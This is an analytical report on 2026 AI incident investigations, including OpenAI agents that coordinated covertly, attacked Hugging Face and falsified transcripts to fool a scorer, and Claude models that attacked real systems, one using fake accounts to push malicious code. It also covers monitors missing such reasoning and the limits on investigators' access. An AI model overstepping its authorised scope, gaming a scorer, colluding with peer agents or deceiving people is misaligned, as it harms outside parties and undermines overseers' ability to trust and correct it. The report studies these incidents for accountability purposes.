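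| Method | Reading, mostly by AI | Reading, questions, edited reruns, the models' internals | Reading, questions, edited reruns |
| Motive found | Mainly to learn how their work was scored | To finish the assigned task | Probably to finish the assigned task |
| Confidence | Good on what the agents said they wanted, but no test of whether it caused the attack | Good that some of the reasoning was biased, weak on whether the models knew it | Good that the reasoning was biased, weaker on why |

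### The attack on Hugging Face

Starting on 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. An estimated 30 to 40% of the exercises can't be solved that way, although nobody intended this.

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

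The early explanation was that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Willison (2026), for example, wrote in July that a model had hacked Hugging Face to try to get the solutions to its test. But the agents hardly needed the solutions, because within hours of setting up their message board they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise without doing it.

The agents worried about the scoring. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face, which might show how the scorer worked and so how to fool it.

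As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents were wrong about how they would be scored. OpenAI's scoring did not involve reading transcripts, so the agents could have got full marks just by handing in the flags. Davidson's account of a reason as a want combined with a belief is useful here because the agents' belief was false. An investigator who knew how the scoring worked, but not what the agents thought about it, would have found the attack pointless.

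To identify the agents' motives, the investigators had an AI analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive detected | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
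| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose learning about the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. These motives are hard to separate because an agent might want records of other runs to learn about the scorer. The early explanation was therefore more incomplete than wrong. However, many agents were already sure that their exercise had no solution, which makes it less likely that they were mainly looking for one.

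The figure of 97 also explains less than it seems to. The agents turned to Hugging Face that morning because they had the opportunity. Only about 20% of the active agents were taking part until one of them showed that a way in worked, and then the share rose to over 90%. Their interest in the scorer doesn't explain the timing, since agents on the message board had been trying to fool it for days.

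The best evidence for the motive may be that one agent seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face's systems when the attack stopped being useful. This agent, which coordinated much of the cheating, had sent others to find out whether those systems were connected to the ExploitGym practice programs, and they found no connection. An agent that wanted Hugging Face's data for its own sake would have had no reason to lose interest. Activity also fell among the other agents, but this is weaker evidence because many of their runs had ended at the same moment.

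### "Peers doing it"

The exercise's instructions made clear that agents should use only the specified weakness. One agent noted that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues checked 10 to 30 transcripts for this kind of awareness and found that agents often recognised that what they were doing was unintended. They found no agent that had concluded that the attack was part of its task. By the test used in model forensics, this was misalignment rather than a mistake, even if the agents only wanted a good score.

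The agents gave simple reasons for going ahead anyway. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another carried on but did not use access that would have let it shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third proposed to the others that it email a real researcher to ask for data. One of them vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the email was never sent. These cases are rare, but they make it harder to argue that the other agents did not know that limits applied.

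No agent told a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Most of these agents decided that reporting wasn't their task or saw no easy way to do it. Some posted about it on the message board instead.

Some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that the others could learn from the results. One had plenty of its budget left but concluded "Sacrifice rational" because it believed that the scorer would fail it anyway.

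The agents wrote about helping their "peers", which looks like loyalty, but their training could also explain it. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so an agent may have treated a request on the message board much like an instruction from a user. The inquiry's scope didn't include the training, so we can't tell whether the agents cared about each other's success or were doing what they had learned to do when another agent asks. Helping others also turned up in only 21 of the 100 agents that joined the attack, so it explains the experiments better than it explains the break-in.

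The agents put a lot of work into falsifying their own transcripts, and whenever they gave a reason, it was to fool the scorer. The falsification could also look like an attempt to hide from their developers, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people, such as innocent-sounding descriptions attached to malicious files. The agents also made no attempt to disguise their chains of thought, which suggests they weren't worried about human readers. But they may have misjudged what a reader could see, since at least one agent wondered whether its thoughts were recorded at all.

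### What the Hugging Face inquiry could not test

Wijk and colleagues based their account of the agents' motive on what the agents wrote and when they acted. The obvious experiment would be to tell the agents that nobody will read their transcripts. If they attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool a scorer, most of them should then submit their flags and stop. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run this experiment because they had no access to HPIM, and OpenAI said that its own researchers no longer had access either.

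The records were fairly complete by the end. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that had sent them and six more to a likely sender. Earlier, the roughly 285 transcripts available on their second visit covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of intrusion.

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified entries. All the ones the investigators found were small, obvious tests. A careful forgery would be harder to spot. An earlier search for deception had missed even the obvious ones, which the investigators found only when they looked again on a later visit.

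A bigger problem is that the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. They did this because many transcripts were too long for anyone to read in the time available. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It made errors that people took some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

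Bias in the reader who classified the motives would affect some findings more than others. A sympathetic reader would have had little reason to prefer "wanting to fool a scorer" to "wanting to steal answers", because it is no more flattering. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is much more vulnerable, because a sympathetic or dishonest reader would understate deception. The investigators also did not have time to check the classification behind the table of motives in detail.

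Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the safeguards that had failed and the company's plans to fix them. Those subjects were left to OpenAI, which published its own post-mortem the same day, 26 August. Wijk and colleagues had not seen it and did not try to confirm its claims. Failed safeguards can explain how agents that OpenAI meant to isolate could reach Hugging Face, but not why some 700 agents used that access. Fixing the safeguards would help whatever the agents wanted.

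### Four Claude models and the real internet

Anthropic's four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a flag. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the three incidents known at the time. The company thought Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, writing that the models' own statements about their beliefs had not been enough to support it.

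For the new assessment, researchers stopped a transcript partway through and asked the model questions, or edited what it had seen and reran the model from that point. They also examined the model's internals.

| Model | What it did | What it said about its targets | What stopped it in edited reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise | A clear sign that it lacked permission |
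| An unreleased Claude model | Broke into systems near its assigned target | Part of a replica of the internet | A statement in its own reasoning that the systems were real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, then entered a company's database | Simulated | An unambiguous statement that the internet was real |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to quit | Part of the exercise | Not tested |

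Opus 4.7 comes closest to having made an honest mistake. It said yes 89% of the time when researchers asked whether the company was real, and 75% of the time when they asked whether it had permission. If the attack depended on the belief about permission, removing that belief should have prevented it, and removing doubts about the company should have made no difference. The results roughly matched this prediction. The model engaged with the company in about 69% of unedited reruns, and in 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice that access was forbidden cut this to 23%, nearly all of it just reading, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

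But the belief was very weak. When researchers asked who had given permission, the model acknowledged every time that nobody had. It had almost never considered this, in the original run or in the reruns. Anthropic calls this recklessness, which seems fair because the model deleted a user's account without checking.

After its target shut down partway through the exercise, the unreleased model did run a long series of tests to check whether the internet it could reach was real. It wrongly concluded that somebody had built a copy of the whole internet. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking.

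When researchers reran the model from the same point in this transcript, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The rate fell to zero when they replaced the company's name with an invented one, so the real name did affect the model's behaviour. But the model's backing off in the original run may have been mostly chance, and someone who read only that transcript would conclude too readily that the model respects real companies once it notices them.

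The same model usually stopped when it had a way to. When researchers let it end the exercise without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, but the command didn't work. So these two models attacked strangers partly because their exercise had become impossible and they had no good way to stop. The trouble at OpenAI also started with impossible exercises.

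### Mythos 5 carries on

The Mythos 5 incident worried Anthropic most. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic wanted to know whether this belief led it to act.

Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results that the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

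Some of this gap is reasonable. Mythos 5 had read in its instructions that it had no internet access, so it had grounds to expect a simulation, and the fresh copies had not seen those instructions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a simulation start at 99 to 1, and that each sign of a real system is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent signs would make the real internet more likely, because doubling seven times multiplies the odds by 128. The signs weren't independent, since a very good simulation would produce all of them together. But Mythos 5 saw far more than seven, never systematically tested whether it was on the real internet, and tried things that hardly belong in a hacking exercise, such as searching for cryptocurrency.

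Its answers to questions also changed suspiciously. Soon after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged in up to about 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the malicious software, it almost never did, even though the evidence that it was on the real internet had only grown. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise.

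In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered its estimate to 2% or less, though it had learned nothing new about the target. Across all cases in which it admitted some risk and researchers pressed it like this, it took the admission back 56% of the time and stopped or scaled down its plans 7% of the time.

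The strongest evidence comes from the edited reruns. Just before the model committed to its plan, researchers added signs that the internet was real. In 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, the model then wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real. It still went ahead with the attack about 45% of the time, the same as before. If the model had thought the attack acceptable because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack rarer.

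But when one added line stated that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the model wasn't willing to attack targets it had been told were real, but it treated any remaining doubt as permission to go ahead, which is a rather different disposition from the one Anthropic described in July.

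Anthropic also found that the model's recent activity made it more likely to keep going. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. Researchers saw the same pattern in the other two incidents they studied closely.

The evidence from inside the model adds little. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, a natural-language autoencoder's description of the model's internal state suggested that the environment was real. These tools sometimes invent details, and Anthropic treats the result as only a weak hint that the model had doubts it didn't write down.

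Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that the models had a goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide evidence. Their motive seems to have been to finish the exercise, and the problem was how readily they found reasons to keep going. Such reasons can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

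### Mythos 5 in the UK tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its hacking tests 122 times in July 2026, deliberately giving the agents internet access. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst one, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

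Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling this "a severe form of dishonesty". In August the institute did not know how far the dishonesty extended to the model's own reasoning. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute was not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

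The institute's researchers tried to find out with another kind of edited rerun. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue while software imitated the outside world, or asked it about the maintainer.

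After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every run after all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This looks worse than Anthropic's result, in which a single clear line was enough to stop the original plan. Where the information appeared may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put its line in the most recent text the model had read, while the institute put its additions in a summary that still contained the model's old claims about the maintainer, so the summary contradicted itself. That excuses some confusion, but hardly excuses continuing after an instruction not to attack.

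Mythos 5's answers to the researchers' questions suggest that it could work out that it was attacking a real person, but they don't establish that it had done so while it was working. Kimi K2 Thinking's excuses for cheating raised the same difficulty. Across the models that the institute tested, only 11 to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so a model may often attack without having considered whether it would cause such harm. The gap between models' answers and their actions also depends on what they are asked. Six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that this would cause real harm. When researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear gap.

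Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion it needed shaped how it read the evidence. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so it doesn't show whether the maintainer was a human or an AI.

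All the invalid arguments investigators found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence about motive than it seems, because the maintainer was a real person, and arguments for a true conclusion are more likely to be sound. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so it was probably able to recognise that they were invalid. It also became more inclined to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, without evidence to justify the change. Anthropic had found the same shift in a different incident.

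The researchers think the model was most likely motivated by completing its task, but they admit that its motivation is difficult to analyse. They had no information about how Anthropic had trained it.

### Why did newer models do better?

To see how common the behaviour was, the institute built 100 simulated hacking exercises that could lead an agent to attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

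| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
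| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column shows different reasons for the zeros. Opus 5.5 mostly declined on principle, but GPT-5.5 mostly declined because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with GPT-5.5's attitude might go ahead.

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated.

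In September, Anthropic had already suggested training as a factor. It could not find a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's reinforcement learning reduced such reasoning on a test the training had not included. Because this experiment changed the training itself, it is better evidence than a comparison of finished models. But it measured biased reasoning, not attacks, and Anthropic claims only that the added exercises may account for some of the improvement.

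The institute's researchers say they can't tell whether training helped, because the newer Claude models were much more likely to recognise the exercises as tests of their alignment and may have behaved better for that reason. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in such a test in only 2% of its runs.

Suspecting that its surroundings are fake can make a model more willing to attack, because an attack on an imaginary person harms nobody. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% figure may overstate what it would do on the real internet. In Anthropic's simulation of its Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after saying that the environment was simulated.

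Replays of the real incidents avoid some of these problems, because the model sees what the internet actually returned. Anthropic gave newer models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the point where the original model committed to its plan, and let each take one turn. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. This suggests a real improvement, although the newer models were judging another model's work and may still have suspected a test. The improvement was also uneven, since Opus 5 almost never held back when Anthropic replayed the unreleased model's decision to attack its neighbours.

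A more direct test would be to suppress the newer models' internal signs of suspicion, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and see whether the attacks return. METR is due to review the transcripts from both Anthropic's incidents and the institute's. The institute advises evaluators to count misbehaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says its surroundings aren't real, since Mythos 5 made the same claim about a real person.

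## Who should investigate AI incidents, and with what access?

The UK AI Security Institute could investigate Mythos 5's attack without asking Anthropic for transcripts, because it had run the tests itself. Most outside investigators depend on the developer for nearly everything. METR set out what they would need in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, published on 28 July 2026. A day later it agreed terms with OpenAI for the inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, so we can compare what METR wanted with what it got.

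### What METR asked for

METR wants AI companies to log every incident in which an agent clearly goes against its users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions that METR thinks the investigations should answer.

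To understand the misbehaviour itself, investigators would establish which models took part and under what conditions, which safeguards were active, and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They would also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded with each other, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

The remaining questions are whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning encouraged the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause or only stop this version of the problem.

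METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or working copies of the environment, interviews with staff, and AI-assisted searches of the training data, for example to learn how often similar incidents happened during training. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests retraining a model without some of the data.

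Transcripts and reruns help explain what one model did. Investigators also need access to the developer's training process, because whether the next model will do the same depends on it.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. This is sensible, provided somebody does the full investigation afterwards, but a company that has already published an outside report will be under less pressure to allow another.

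### What OpenAI allowed

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. The table compares their access with METR's proposal.

| METR's proposal | The OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | No access to HPIM, which made up about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts in the end, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
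| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retraining without some of the data | Outside the agreed scope |

The two sides agreed on seven questions for the investigators to answer. Six closely followed METR's proposal: which models took part and whether OpenAI meant to release them, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the exercise itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a fair question, since many of the agents had an impossible task, but it also shifted some attention from the models to a test that other people had designed.

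The agreement left out three of the questions METR had proposed: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and how training had produced the behaviour and how OpenAI could correct it. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation.

The first exclusion matters because there was probably a pattern. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to build unauthorised message boards since at least May. An investigator who could follow this up might learn whether the tendency began with a particular change in training. Without knowing that, it is hard to tell whether removing the impossible exercises would be enough.

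The dates also limited what the inquiry could establish about motive. It covered 26 June to 13 July, but OpenAI reported that agents broke into its own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July. Wijk and colleagues had no transcripts of the later break-in, so they could not check whether those agents were still looking for the scorer. That would support the investigators' explanation of the first break-in, while a different goal would require changing it.

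OpenAI let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work, and could redact anything else that wasn't public. It removed some information about how it had trained and used HPIM, citing intellectual property. It also limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought, although their private report had contained more than a hundred. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. Paraphrases weaken a report about reasons, because readers can't check whether "I should use this" is what the agent wrote or the investigators' interpretation.

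Wijk and colleagues said that, apart from the redactions they described, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

The investigators admitted in a footnote that METR's dependence on good working relationships with AI companies had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and there is no sign that they changed a finding to please OpenAI. But emphasis affects what readers take from a report, and readers can't know which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

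The arrangement did have advantages. The three investigators might well have learned less in six days if they had relied on a court order and faced hostile lawyers. When they complained that their first set of transcripts was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much larger one. It also let them use its models for the analysis for free, which was worth about $400,000, and METR took no payment.

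### Anthropic's broader agreement

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers would get this access.

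METR's involvement had already helped uncover an incident. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins by its models and found three. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Claude was looking for misconduct by other copies of Claude, so this search has the same weakness as OpenAI's use of a model to read transcripts of an attack it had taken part in. Still, a company is likely to search more carefully if outsiders will look at the same files.

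METR's first major publication after the announcement used the old terms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, partly because its precautions would probably catch or limit serious misbehaviour. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or stopped them publishing it, but did neither.

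They agreed the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

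A reader who had only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much. Too much trust in monitoring also affects investigations, because people can't investigate incidents they haven't noticed. Jurkovic and colleagues could tell the public which conclusion the hidden examples supported. That is far better than saying nothing, but other experts can't judge whether Jurkovic and colleagues interpreted the examples correctly.

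On 5 November, METR published two assessments based on much broader access. They examine how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research rather than investigate an incident, but they show how the new terms work. METR may state whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depend on the redacted material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions and describe the missing evidence in general terms.

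METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have passed the company's early warning threshold. The redactions therefore seem to hide evidence more than criticism.

Hidden evidence is a bigger problem when experts might interpret it differently. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. The experts who reviewed the FBI's work on the USS Iowa explosion all had the same file but disagreed. If Congress had heard from only one of them, it would not have known about the disagreement.

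### Is an embedded evaluator independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify auditors with such ties.

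The criticism about authority is correct, and METR can't resolve it through better conduct. The criticism about independence is harder to judge. METR has published conclusions unwelcome to Anthropic, but its staff may also share assumptions with Anthropic's that neither group notices. Staffing should improve, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But more money won't produce many people who both understand these models and have no friends at the companies, because the field is small.

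Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the best reason for accepting some closeness between investigators and developers. Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release, so they would not have tested the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The argument is sound, although Apollo, which tests AI models for scheming, has an interest in the conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

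Bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks and rotate them so that they don't come to see everything as the bank does. AI companies could do something similar by admitting evaluators from more than one organisation. That would also produce second opinions on evidence that the public never sees.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated OpenAI's agents, doubts that private access is enough. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that an auditor can verify a claim only if there are agreed methods for testing it, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Researchers will have trouble developing one if the evidence stays inside a few companies and everyone else receives only a verdict. Wider access to evidence also helps people investigate motives. The dispute about whether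 o3 had underperformed on purpose progressed because an outsider with relevant data could publicly challenge the researchers' explanation.

### Why companies set limits

The companies redact evidence mainly because of competition. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This reason is stronger in AI than in most industries, because a detail that helps a rival train a more capable model could also lead to more dangerous AI sooner. It justifies removing a training method or the size of a computing budget. It is a much weaker reason to remove an agent's explanation of why it ignored its instructions, although such an explanation can sometimes reveal how a developer trained the model.

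Security is another reason. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted HPIM, a reasonable precaution for a model that had just helped to hack another company. This also stopped the investigators from testing the agents' motive with edited reruns. OpenAI could have allowed a few reruns on isolated machines, with simulated outside services and its own staff watching.

Giving outsiders more access also creates more places where information can leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for publicly available models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. It believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Investigators can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and taking no data away, as they did at OpenAI.

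The need for speed is a better reason to limit an investigation's scope than its access. OpenAI was still investigating the attack when METR and Redwood arrived, and an outside report four weeks after the agreement was more useful to worried customers and lawmakers than a complete one would have been the following spring. But a company can publish a quick report and keep the evidence for a longer one. If it deletes the model or the logs, later investigators will be unable to examine them, like the scientists who wanted to examine the Iowa's fibres and found that the Navy had lost them.

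### What companies have to report

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents to the authorities. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the deadlines in the table come from a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply.

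| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach | Death or injury caused by tampering with or theft of a model, or by loss of control of one; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer by a model | Largely the same as in California |
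| Deadline | 2 to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the most urgent cases, the police or another suitable authority | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
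| Explanation required | An analysis of the root cause | A short, plain description and the reasons the incident qualifies | A short, plain description and the reasons the incident qualifies |

Only the EU's code requires anything like an explanation of the model's behaviour. The developer has to describe the outputs that led to the harm and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. A developer could satisfy this by describing the circumstances well, without addressing what the model was trying to do. The developer writes the analysis itself, and the code doesn't require it to rerun the incident or search the training data.

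The American laws mainly cover very serious harm. The attack on Hugging Face killed and injured nobody, so in California the duty to report it would probably depend on the provision about deception. That provision covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. A catastrophe here is, roughly, an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage.

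OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts, but apparently to fool an automated scorer rather than people. It is debatable whether this counts as deceiving the developer, or whether it made a catastrophe more likely. Under the law, the duty to report therefore depends partly on what a model was trying to do, which the company has to decide within days, before anyone has investigated properly. A simpler trigger, such as any unauthorised entry by an agent into someone else's systems, would avoid this problem. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, identifies the same weakness in the American approach, which does not deal well with serious incidents in testing and training that pose no immediate risk of catastrophe.

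### Who could compel the evidence?

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, compared OpenAI's terms to an aircraft manufacturer limiting the scope of a crash investigation, which he thought would infuriate the public. Fortune (2026) quoted him when calling for a regulator that could investigate AI incidents and force companies to hand over evidence.

The comparison is a good one, although manufacturers are more involved in air crash investigations than it may suggest. The NTSB usually invites them to take part because they know the aircraft best. But it can subpoena documents, it decides what to investigate, and it alone determines the probable cause. It also regularly handles trade secrets, and the law lets it publish them when necessary to protect health and safety, after giving the company a chance to comment. NTSB staff don't need to worry about being invited back, because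 a manufacturer that dislikes one report can't refuse to cooperate with the next investigation.

A board for AI would need some powers that matter less in aviation. It would have to be able to order a company to preserve a model, its training records and its logs immediately after an incident, because a developer can delete all of them without leaving physical evidence. It would also need permission to run the model, on the company's computers if necessary. Aviation authorities keep safety inquiries separate from questions of blame, and an AI board would also have to offer staff some protection, or engineers would stop writing down their doubts about training.

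Hiring would be the hardest part. The board would compete with AI companies for the same few researchers, and the companies pay far more, so it would probably have to borrow people from groups like METR and Redwood. But at the board, those people would have legal powers and would not need to worry about offending a company.

The US Senate already has such powers but uses them differently. midian182 reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry and wanted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to answer 16 questions by 1 October. Senator Richard Blumenthal sent his own questions, including whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. On 30 September, Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". METR's president, Chris Painter, stressed in his testimony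 that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

Congress can demand documents and embarrass a company that refuses. In the Iowa case, its hearings led to the tests that undermined the Navy's theory, but GAO and the Sandia scientists did that technical work over many months. A subcommittee can find out what a company knew by asking questions, but finding out why 700 agents joined an attack requires experiments by someone with access to the model.

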